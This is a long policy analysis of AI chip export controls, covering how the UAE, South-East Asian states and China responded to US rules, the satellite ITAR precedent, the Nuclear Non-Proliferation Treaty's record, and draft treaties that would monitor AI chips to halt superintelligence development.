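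G42's permission is somewhat like an operating licence because it lapses automatically unless renewed. But it covers purchases, so if it lapsed, G42 would keep the chips it had and need BIS's approval to buy more. The terms also give G42, the UAE's leading AI company, a reason to become American, which would place it more firmly under US law.

The division of ownership might bind the UAE more tightly than any published security condition. Suppose the UAE fits the importer in the worked example, with 500,000 installed chips and another 500,000 arriving each year, and American firms operate four-fifths of the installed ones. If the UAE broke with Washington, those firms could shut down their data centres. Combined with an embargo, this would leave the country with 100,000 working chips after two years instead of 1.5 million, a bindingness of 93%. An embargo alone would bind it by 67%. The arrangement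 would have most of the effect of an operating licence without any change to the chips. However, the UAE could seize the data centres, and since the chips have no disabling function, its engineers might eventually get many of them working again.

The UAE had also reduced its alternatives before the deal. G42 said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware, under American pressure and to keep its American partners. In the model, this lowered *R*, the number of chips the UAE could expect each year after a break, which raised its exit cost. The move resembles Williamson's hostage, which a party hands over so that the other side will trust it.

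Saudi Arabia's terms are less clear. Humain has announced large projects with American companies, including a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, but the July 2026 rule covers only the UAE.

### South-East Asia

The November rule was bad news for the South-East Asian governments, which had no comparable deal, but none of them rejected it. Singapore, home to the cloud company Megaspeed, said it did not condone firms using their link with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the rule with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, has allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. A Thai vice-minister said Thailand had prepared for the rule and would examine its data centres more closely, and Indonesia said it was reviewing the text.

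Malaysia had begun cooperating earlier. From July 2025 it required a permit for the export or transit of American AI chips. In the week before the November rule, its trade ministry was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country, Ang reports. The minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Indonesian officials had raided the office of a Megaspeed subsidiary at the request of American investigators and found server racks with no chips in them.

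Despite cooperation in the region, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List of foreign firms that face special export restrictions on 23 November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Commerce also said in the November rule that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions. A government that refused to cooperate could therefore lose trade as well as chips. Fear of American tariffs, which is separate from dependence on compute, may also explain the polite replies.

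Malaysia has also hedged, considering Huawei chips for its small national AI project while cooperating with Washington over Nvidia's. Buying from Huawei might show American officials that Malaysia had some choice of supplier.

### China

China reacted sharply to the idea of trackable chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator referred to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for less than three months and did not yet apply to any chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

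Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told the largest technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. State-funded data centres came under pressure to use domestic chips. Beijing cited security, but the policy also guaranteed customers for Huawei and its domestic competitors.

Washington meanwhile relaxed some of its own limits. From January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Exporters had to show that shipments of a chip to China and Macau would not exceed half of that chip's shipments to American customers, and that Chinese buyers would screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that none of the nearly 880,000 chips American officials had approved for Chinese buyers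 had shipped by 11 May. Nvidia later stopped selling H200s to China.

Beijing's policy was only part of the reason so few of these chips arrived. Many American legislators also opposed the sales. Congress was about to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the same defence bill, and the Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Chinese companies wanted independence from Nvidia less than their government did, and demand for American technology continued. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland, and Chinese AI developers kept renting better ones abroad.

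### What explains the different responses

These responses fit the claim that hardware commitments bind importers more than producers. The importers accepted reporting duties, inspections and foreign operators in return for chips, while the partial producer objected to possible tracking and promoted its own chips. The importers accepted these terms even though no chip could switch itself off. The prospect of losing future deliveries seems to have been enough, as the worked example would suggest for states still building data centres quickly.

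But the United States made the two groups different offers. It offered the UAE very large numbers of the best chips, while it offered China an older model, with 25% of the sales revenue going to the American government. China therefore had less to lose by refusing. The controls were also meant to hold China back, whereas Washington wanted the Gulf states as customers and partners.

Alliances explain several cases that chipmaking ability does not. Russia and Iran cannot make AI chips, so dependence should make them cooperative, but they turn to smuggling and Chinese suppliers. South Korea could probably replace more of its AI chips than any other state. Its government supports domestic designers such as Rebellions, but the country still relies heavily on Nvidia, which announced plans in October 2025 to supply it with more than 260,000 chips. The stated reason for the UAE's treatment in the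 July 2026 rule is its military cooperation with the United States, including its help in a recent American operation. China's campaign for self-sufficiency in chips is also older than any proposal to track them, as China set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014.

A state's willingness to refuse chip controls seems to depend mainly on its politics, and its ability to refuse mainly on its industry. Russia is willing to do without American approval but has no good substitute for American chips. South Korea has more of the industry but little reason to refuse. China has some of both the willingness and the ability. The observed cases therefore support the narrower claim that an importer that wants to keep building data centres will accept a good deal of supervision from a friendly supplier. None of the Gulf or South-East Asian states has yet tried to defy the controls, so nobody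 knows whether the consequences of defiance would keep one of them compliant during a serious dispute.

### Would controls drive customers away?

Huang told Congress that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei gets a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. This is an old argument, and the Business Times column considers it the strongest that opponents of export controls have. On this view, controls become less effective over time because they lead customers and rivals to develop alternatives. The best-known precedent is export controls on satellites.

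In 1998, after American companies had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches, Congress passed a law that moved commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list. From March 1999, a satellite or part on the list needed a State Department licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), even if the part was only one component in a European satellite. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded with "ITAR-free" satellites that contained no listed American parts. China could buy these and launch them on its own rockets, as it did with Chinasat 6B in 2007.

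American manufacturers lost business, though it is hard to say how much of the loss the rules caused. A commonly repeated industry estimate is that their share of the commercial satellite market fell from about 83% before 1999 to about 50% afterward. But the telecommunications slump after 2000 also cut orders, and European manufacturers were already strong competitors. A survey of the American space industry by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, published in 2007, found a smaller effect, with companies attributing lost sales of roughly $600 million a year to ITAR, a small part of the industry's revenue.

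The European alternative was also less independent than its name implied. The State Department concluded that some of these satellites contained controlled parts from Aeroflex, an American company, which agreed to a penalty in 2013. Thales Alenia then dropped the ITAR-free line. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the less strict Commerce Department list but kept the ban on sending them to China.

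Satellite buyers got around the controls because a European company with decades of experience built a product about as good as the American one. AI chip buyers have no supplier like that, since Huawei's chips are slower and too scarce. A Gulf state that wanted 500,000 chips a year in 2026 was therefore in a worse position than a satellite operator in 2005, and the satellite precedent gives importers little reason to expect an early escape. It is a better guide to China, which has the engineers and the home market to develop a substitute. China's chips, like the European satellites, have also depended on foreign parts, such as TSMC's dies and Korean memory.

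Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year, and could waive the tracking rules if they put American firms at too great a disadvantage against untracked foreign chips. The Match Act, also due to go into the defence bill, aims to limit the supply of foreign substitutes by restricting sales to China of chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Eastland reports that American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, then impose the controls on foreign companies if necessary. An earlier draft would have barred ASML's staff from maintaining machines already in China, but the final version lets them do so with American permission.

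Control of chipmaking tools could keep China's replacement rate low for years, which would limit how much importers could buy from Huawei. The United States had no comparable hold over Europe's satellite factories in 1999. But this control would also give Dutch and Japanese toolmakers a reason to remove American components from their machines, much as Thales Alenia did with its satellites.

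## The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent: its text and its record

The United States imposed its chip export controls on other countries without asking for their agreement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is closer to what advocates of an AI treaty have in mind. It has been in force since 1970, and states without nuclear weapons signed it alongside states that had them. Its record shows how a treaty with two classes of member works in practice, and what happened when states left it, broke it or refused to join.

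### What the treaty requires of each class

Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, namely the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of what it can build. India first exploded a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, so either could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five could veto under Article VIII.

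Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state get them. It does not limit their own arsenals. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make or receive such weapons, or seek help in making them. Article III requires these members to accept safeguards, which are inspections and material accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It also forbids all members from supplying them with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless the material is subject to safeguards.

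In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members also undertake to share equipment, materials and information, with special attention to developing countries.

Article VI contains the main duty on the nuclear-weapon states, although it applies to every party. Each must negotiate in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but the article sets no deadline. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty includes concluding the negotiations, but nobody has enforced it. The Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom over this duty, but the court dismissed the case in 2016 without ruling on the substance, because it found that the two states had not been in a legal dispute when the case began.

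Article X allows nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states alike to leave the treaty if they decide that "extraordinary events" related to its subject have put their supreme interests at risk. A departing state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. The treaty called for a conference after 25 years to decide its future, and in 1995 that conference extended it indefinitely. By agreeing to this, the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the chance to make another extension depend on progress towards disarmament.

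### Inspections for one class, offers from the other

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states is set out in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under it, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, wherever it carries them out, which is why these safeguards are called "full-scope" or "comprehensive". Their exclusive purpose, according to the IAEA, is to verify that the state does not divert the material to nuclear explosives.

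A state under safeguards reports its stocks of uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the reports with what they measure, count and film on site. They try to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to react. In the terms used for chips, safeguards are a reporting mechanism, and they depend on a complete list of sites. The IAEA learned this after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had safeguards in force. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

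The treaty requires no safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states. Each has instead made a "voluntary offer", which the IAEA's *Technical Study on Different Modalities of the Application of Safeguards* lists as a separate category. The state decides which facilities are open to inspection and excludes its military sites. The IAEA may choose among those facilities, and with a limited budget it inspects only a few. The United States and the United Kingdom first made their offers in 1967 because West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and spare American and British competitors. The offers were never meant to constrain the five states' weapons.

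Nvidia makes a similar distinction by exempting American cloud companies from its monitoring software. An AI treaty would need more than voluntary offers from the states with the most compute.

A third kind of agreement covers states outside the NPT. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, these agreements follow an older model and apply to particular items. India, for example, accepts inspectors at a reactor it imported, but the inspectors have no right to see a plant it built for its weapons programme.

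### Comparison with a chip-based treaty

The table compares the NPT with a treaty that would set the same AI rules for all its members and enforce them through governed chips.

| Point | NPT | Chip-based AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the line | A nuclear explosion before 1 January 1967 | How much of the chip supply chain a state controls now |
| Duties of the upper class | Not to spread weapons, and to negotiate on disarmament | The same as everyone's on paper |
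| What the lower class gets | Nuclear trade and neighbours without nuclear weapons | Advanced chips and limits on the strongest developers, if these hold |
| Who enforces | The IAEA inspects; the Security Council, where the five have vetoes, may act | Whoever signs the licences, and the states that supply the chips |
| Cost of leaving | Future nuclear trade, and perhaps sanctions | Future chips, and installed ones if they need licences |

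The line between chip producers and importers depends on present capability, so an importer that built a complete chip industry would become a producer without anyone's permission. India, by contrast, could not become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty however many weapons it built. The movable line may seem fairer, but it also gives importers a reason to build their own factories and existing producers a reason to stop them, for instance by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment.

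The NPT's inequality is written into its text, where everyone can see and dispute it. At the review conference every five years, a diplomat from a non-nuclear-weapon state can cite Article VI and ask what the nuclear-weapon states have done to disarm. If a chip treaty set equal rules, its inequality would lie in who held the keys and the factories, and an importer would have no article to cite. But equal rules would place the same prohibitions on the strongest states as on everyone else, which the NPT has never done.

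The NPT and a chip treaty also differ in what a state keeps when it leaves. A state that withdraws from the NPT keeps its trained engineers, its nuclear material and its reactors, which can run without the IAEA's approval. Inspections end, because its comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only while it is a party to the treaty. The supplier may have a contractual right to take back equipment and fuel, as the United States has under many of its agreements, but would need the state's cooperation to collect them. A state that left a chip treaty would also keep its engineers and any models it had trained, but if its chips needed licences, it would soon have no working chips to run the models on.

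Fuel is the closest nuclear equivalent to an expiring licence, since a reactor must reload every year or two. Suppose a state has enough imported fuel for 18 months, leaves the treaty, and finds no supplier for the next five years. Over those five years it would get 30% of the nuclear electricity it had expected, a bindingness of 70%. An additional one-year reserve would lower the bindingness to 50%. If nuclear power supplied a quarter of the state's electricity, it would lose less than a fifth of its total supply even without the extra reserve. Chip licences, by contrast, would expire within months, and the chips might run much of a country's economy. Stockpiling spare chips would not help if they needed licences too.

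In practice, the NPT also binds some non-nuclear-weapon states more than others, though their duties under it are identical. Japan has its own uranium enrichment plants and tens of tonnes of separated plutonium, all under safeguards. The UAE has four large reactors but cannot make fuel for them. Japan could therefore leave the treaty and build a weapon far sooner. This difference is the nearest nuclear parallel to the claim that chip-based commitments bind importers more than producers. It arose because Article IV lets members acquire sensitive technology as long as they use it peacefully.

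### Tarapur: the record of one fuel importer

India's experience at Tarapur shows what happens when a supplier cuts off a state that depends on it. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay. General Electric built the station's two reactors, which began commercial operation in 1969. India agreed to run the station only on American fuel and to accept safeguards there. India's position was somewhat like that of an importer whose chips accept only one key-holder's signature.

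In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but American fuel continued to arrive at Tarapur, though with delays, because India had not broken the Tarapur agreement.

Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made full-scope safeguards, covering all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, a condition of nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state. India counted as one because it first tested a device after the NPT's 1967 cutoff, and it refused the safeguards. President Carter approved a further shipment in 1980, and a motion to block it failed in the Senate by two votes. But it was clear that the United States would not honour the rest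 of the 30-year contract, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel.

The station kept running. France supplied fuel until the original agreement expired in 1993, by which time France also required full-scope safeguards. China then supplied some fuel, and Russia did so later. India also developed a substitute fuel made partly with its own plutonium.

The Tarapur case supports the claim about importers in one respect. A foreign legislature changed the terms of a supply contract after the importer had built its power station around it, much as the American rule of November 2026 changed the terms for data centres in Malaysia. But India escaped serious harm, partly because another supplier was willing to step in and partly because India had leverage over the United States. Indian officials argued that if the United States broke the contract, India would be free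 to end the safeguards at Tarapur and extract plutonium from the used fuel stored there, which gave the United States its own reason to find a replacement. An importer with licensed chips would have less leverage of this kind, because the key-holder could disable the chips it had already delivered.

Dependence also failed to prevent the test. India tested in 1974 although Canada and the United States could both punish it, and it was willing to accept the consequences. After Canada withdrew, Indian engineers took until 1981 to finish a half-built reactor in Rajasthan. They then built more reactors of the same type, which run on natural uranium and so need no foreign enrichment plant. But India had little uranium of its own, and by 2008 its reactors were running at roughly half their capacity for lack of fuel.

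### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Indian test exposed a gap in Article III, which governments generally took to require safeguards only on the material they supplied. A state outside the NPT could import one reactor under safeguards and use the knowledge to build another without them. In 1975 seven exporting countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France (which had not joined the NPT), began meeting in London to agree on common rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, called for safeguards on exports and restraint in selling plants that could produce weapons material. In 1992 the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of most sales to non-nuclear-weapon states.

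Without such agreement among suppliers, a cut-off tends to fail. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, attributes the spread of nuclear weapons largely to the interaction of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the states that try to stop transfers. When no cartel of suppliers regulates sales, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder. She argues that the United States and the Soviet Union closed off this route to the bomb, and that the conditions that let them do so may be eroding. Huawei is the potential new entrant in the market for AI chips.

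The group's rules have no legal force, and its members can set them aside by consensus. In September 2008 they did so for India, at the request of the United States. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, to put the civilian ones under safeguards and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and remained outside the NPT. India later placed 14 of the 22 reactors covered by its plan under safeguards, and could soon buy uranium from Russia, France and Kazakhstan.

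The waiver gave a state outside the treaty much of what Article IV offers its members, while Brazil and South Africa had given up their weapons ambitions to join. India obtained it after 34 years, when it had become a large market and a useful partner for the United States against China, though its nuclear industry had changed much less. What an importer loses by leaving a treaty therefore depends partly on whether suppliers expect to need that importer later. An AI treaty could face similar pressure to make an exception for India, or for a Gulf state with a lot of money to invest.

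### Fuel assurances

States that depend on imported nuclear fuel have sought guarantees against an unjust cut-off. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, known as the fuel bank, at a plant in Öskemen, Kazakhstan. Its board approved the bank in 2010, and the first uranium arrived in 2019. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes, roughly one full load for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor. The money came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, and from several governments, including the UAE's. The fuel bank has inspired proposals for reserves of AI chips.

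A state can buy low-enriched uranium from the IAEA's bank if its normal supply fails for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA must have no outstanding concern about diversion. India would not have qualified after 1978, because it had no such agreement. The bank therefore protects members that keep their promises, while those that break them still risk losing their supply. An AI treaty would need a similar body to judge compliance in order to protect importers from an unjust cut-off.

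The reserve is small. The IAEA estimates that one full load can power a large city for three years. The UAE's four reactors have a combined capacity of 5,600 megawatts, so on the same basis the whole bank would run them for about half a year. The bank has probably helped more by making suppliers less tempted to withhold fuel for political leverage, but this is hard to test because no state has yet had to draw on it.

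When advocates first proposed the fuel bank, many developing countries feared that a guaranteed supply would become a reason to deny them their own enrichment plants. The IAEA's board therefore made clear that states could use the bank without giving up any rights. The UAE nevertheless promised, in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. In exchange, it obtained American cooperation, and South Korean companies built its reactors with some American technology. The UAE gave up a possible alternative to make its promises more credible, as it did later when G42 agreed to phase out Chinese hardware.

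### What scholars say holds the treaty together

Accounts of the NPT have tended to describe it either as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons for technology, security and a promise of disarmament, or as a cartel through which the existing nuclear powers shut out competitors. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two in a game-theoretic model, which represents mathematically how states choose when each considers the others' choices. Most states in the model join willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. A minority would build weapons anyway, and the superpowers can restrain them only if the superpowers cooperate and the minority is small.

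Suppose, for example, that the superpowers gain 10 from preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and lose 1 for each state they coerce. They will coerce five unwilling states but not thirty. If one superpower coerced its clients while the other armed its friends, the first would take the losses without the gain, so each needs to know that the other is also enforcing the rules.

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on archival documents and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it. They report that the reactions support the theory and that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. According to a passage quoted in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, they call the cooperation "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense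 of certain other states.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in that forum, accepts the evidence of collusion but doubts Coe and Vaynman's explanation of how it began. They trace it to trouble with newly nuclear allies, such as France and China. Nuti gives more weight to the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States, after which both sides wanted to stabilise Europe and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. He also cites documents showing that enforcement was selective. One Soviet diplomat said the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

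American enforcement was uneven too. Another article that the forum discusses, by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, traces American policy towards Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, none of which was then a party to the treaty. The United States tried to stop each from building nuclear weapons. When it failed, it settled for an understanding that they would not test or announce them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan valuable, the American defence secretary said Washington would set its objections aside "for the time being".

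If the model carries over to AI, a treaty would need the United States and China to act together and most importers to join voluntarily. Letting a governed chip's licence lapse is much less burdensome than imposing sanctions or fighting a war, so the producers could coerce more importers, and the treaty could survive with less goodwill among them. The chips would do little to make a producer easier to coerce. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asks whether China will share the American interest in collusion as the Soviet Union did, and an AI treaty would raise the same question. A brief from the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that the nuclear powers still have good reason to cooperate, but warns of a three-way arms race that would push other states towards weapons of their own.

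It is difficult to establish whether the NPT changed states' behaviour, because states chose whether to join. If 100 states that did not want nuclear weapons joined and ten that did stayed out, membership would be perfectly correlated with restraint even if the treaty affected none of them. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias. They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to accept such commitments, and allowed for this when they compared members with non-members. They found that states that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

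Earlier results were much less clear. Of the 13 quantitative studies in their own summary, reproduced in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The new design deals with the most obvious bias, but a state's record on other treaties may be a poor guide to its secret military plans. Few states have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can change the result. The evidence favours some effect but doesn't show how large it is, and it can't separate the effect of the treaty's text from that of export controls and American alliances.

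### North Korea and Iran

According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, more than 190 countries have joined the treaty, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea is a near exception because it probably separated some plutonium in secret while it was a member.

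North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors then found that its declarations did not match their measurements. In March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested its first weapon in October 2006.

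North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon was home-built and ran on North Korean uranium, so no foreign supplier could stop it by withholding fuel. The promised reactors were years from completion, and the oil had already stopped, so North Korea had few nuclear benefits left to lose when it left the NPT. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until after the nuclear test. The only state to leave the treaty therefore had its own reactor and fuel, as we would expect if such commitments bind importers more than producers. A single case is weak evidence, though. Many importers have stayed because they did not want nuclear weapons, and North Korea was willing to accept poverty and isolation that few other governments would.

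Iran is a longer and less settled case. It joined the treaty early, and its safeguards agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974 (IAEA, 1974). In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, and UN sanctions followed. Iran maintained that Article IV gave it the right to enrich. Its nuclear power station at Bushehr runs on Russian fuel, but its enrichment plants use centrifuges made in Iran. Iran was therefore an importer for electricity but a producer of the material a weapon would need, and only its imports gave foreign suppliers direct leverage over it.

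In 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach, and that June Israel and then the United States bombed its enrichment plants. The bombing disabled installed equipment, roughly as an expired licence would disable a governed chip. Supporters of licences could reasonably say that switching off machines remotely is far better than bombing them. The attacks also hit safeguarded sites in a state that was still a party to the treaty. Iran's government could conclude that membership had shown inspectors where its plants were and had done nothing to protect them. Iranian politicians have often threatened to withdraw, but Iran was still a party when members met to review the treaty in 2026.

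Iran's case is a warning for an AI treaty as well. An importer that reported the location of every chip would reveal where its data centres are to the other parties and to anyone who obtained the list.

### India's case against the treaty and the main reply

India objected from the beginning to the NPT's division of states into two classes. It abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968, according to the roll-call that the IAEA printed with the treaty. The best-known statement of its case is *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), an article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* by Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister. It defended India's decision to test nuclear weapons again in May 1998.

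Singh argued that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made the division permanent. The nuclear-weapon states had set no date for giving up their arsenals, yet insisted that no other country needed one. If nuclear deterrence kept the peace in the West, he saw no reason it should fail in Asia. India had fought wars with China and Pakistan and had no nuclear ally to protect it, so it would accept either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone.

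Singh's argument against the treaty's rationale is strong. No principle explains why China's first test, in 1964, should earn a permanent exemption when India's, in 1974, did not. The drafters chose the cutoff date because it matched the set of nuclear powers at the time. But his argument for India's weapons applies to almost any state with a nuclear-armed rival, including Pakistan, which tested its own weapons two weeks after India's 1998 tests. If every such state acted on it, India itself would probably be less safe.

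Defenders of the treaty reply that its near-universal membership shows that non-nuclear-weapon states gain from it too. A state without nuclear weapons gets some assurance that its neighbours won't have them either. In the 1968 roll-call, four states voted against the treaty and 21 abstained, including France, Brazil, Argentina and Saudi Arabia. All 25 except India have since joined. Brazil and Argentina, which had both pursued sensitive nuclear technology, joined only in the 1990s, after they had begun to inspect each other's facilities.

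Near-universal membership is good evidence that most governments prefer the treaty to having none, but weaker evidence that they find it fair. The superpowers pressed some reluctant states to join, and a country with no prospect of building a bomb gave up very little by signing. An AI treaty would require more of countries that import governed chips, because they would give another party power over computers they use every day.

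The five nuclear-weapon states have done less to disarm than many members expected in 1995. The United States and Russia made deep cuts after the Cold War, but through bilateral treaties, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), a news agency report, gives a total of 12,241 warheads worldwide in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian.

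#### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's latest five-yearly review ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. The 2015 and 2022 reviews had also failed, and *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three consecutive reviews had never failed before. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had circulated four versions of the text but withheld the last because he saw no consensus.

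The immediate obstacle was a paragraph in the draft saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Diplomats said the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded sites. Geo News reports that by then the draft no longer expressed concern about North Korea's weapons or directly called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

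Commentators disagree about the cause of the deadlock. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House (2026), in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, blames both the Iran war and the five nuclear-weapon states' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. Both explanations could be right, since a text without commitments from the five would have given other members little reason to press Iran and the United States to compromise. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

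The treaty still had 191 parties during the conference, and none left because the conference failed. The members' duties do not depend on an agreed review, so the NPT can continue for years without one. An AI treaty would be less likely to survive a deadlock. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little since 1970, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, so an AI treaty's members would have to keep revising their limits. If they could not agree, the old rules would stay in the chips, and importers would be less able than producers to replace them.

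## Draft treaties that try to bind producers too

The NPT lets its five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals and choose which facilities inspectors may see. Two related drafts of an AI treaty would instead put the strongest AI states under the same limits and inspections as everyone else. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The other draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is written as a series of treaty articles and appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Its drafters stress that they are not experts in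 international law.

Both drafts would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic calculations of AI training), about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be open to review and monitoring.

The drafts differ over who decides. Scher and colleagues would start with an Executive Council of only the United States and China, because a small council can change the rules quickly. They would add other powerful states later. The annotated draft has a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. Each member has one vote, so the elected members could outvote the permanent ones.

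### Chips in declared sites

Under Article V of the annotated draft, each party would have 120 days to gather its AI chips into sites declared to a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). This would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Parties would have to update their register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Article VII adds continuous inspection, and the ISIA could have chips switched off if it could not verify how their owners were using them.

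The drafters rely on inspectors because they don't trust the security of today's chips. In their notes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they estimate that on-chip mechanisms good enough for this purpose are two to five years away. Installing them in existing chips might take another year or two.

These inspections would apply to American and Chinese data centres on the same terms as Indian ones. No nuclear-weapon state has accepted inspections on equal terms with other states under the NPT. But a state that leaves the new treaty can expel the inspectors and keep its chips running, so *m* is 0 for both producers and importers.

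### Factories and chipmaking machines

Article VI would also have the ISIA track each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until it reached a declared site, and monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory. Any factory the ISIA could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. The drafters consider this feasible because, they say, probably only two or three plants support the TSMC process used to make most AI chips.

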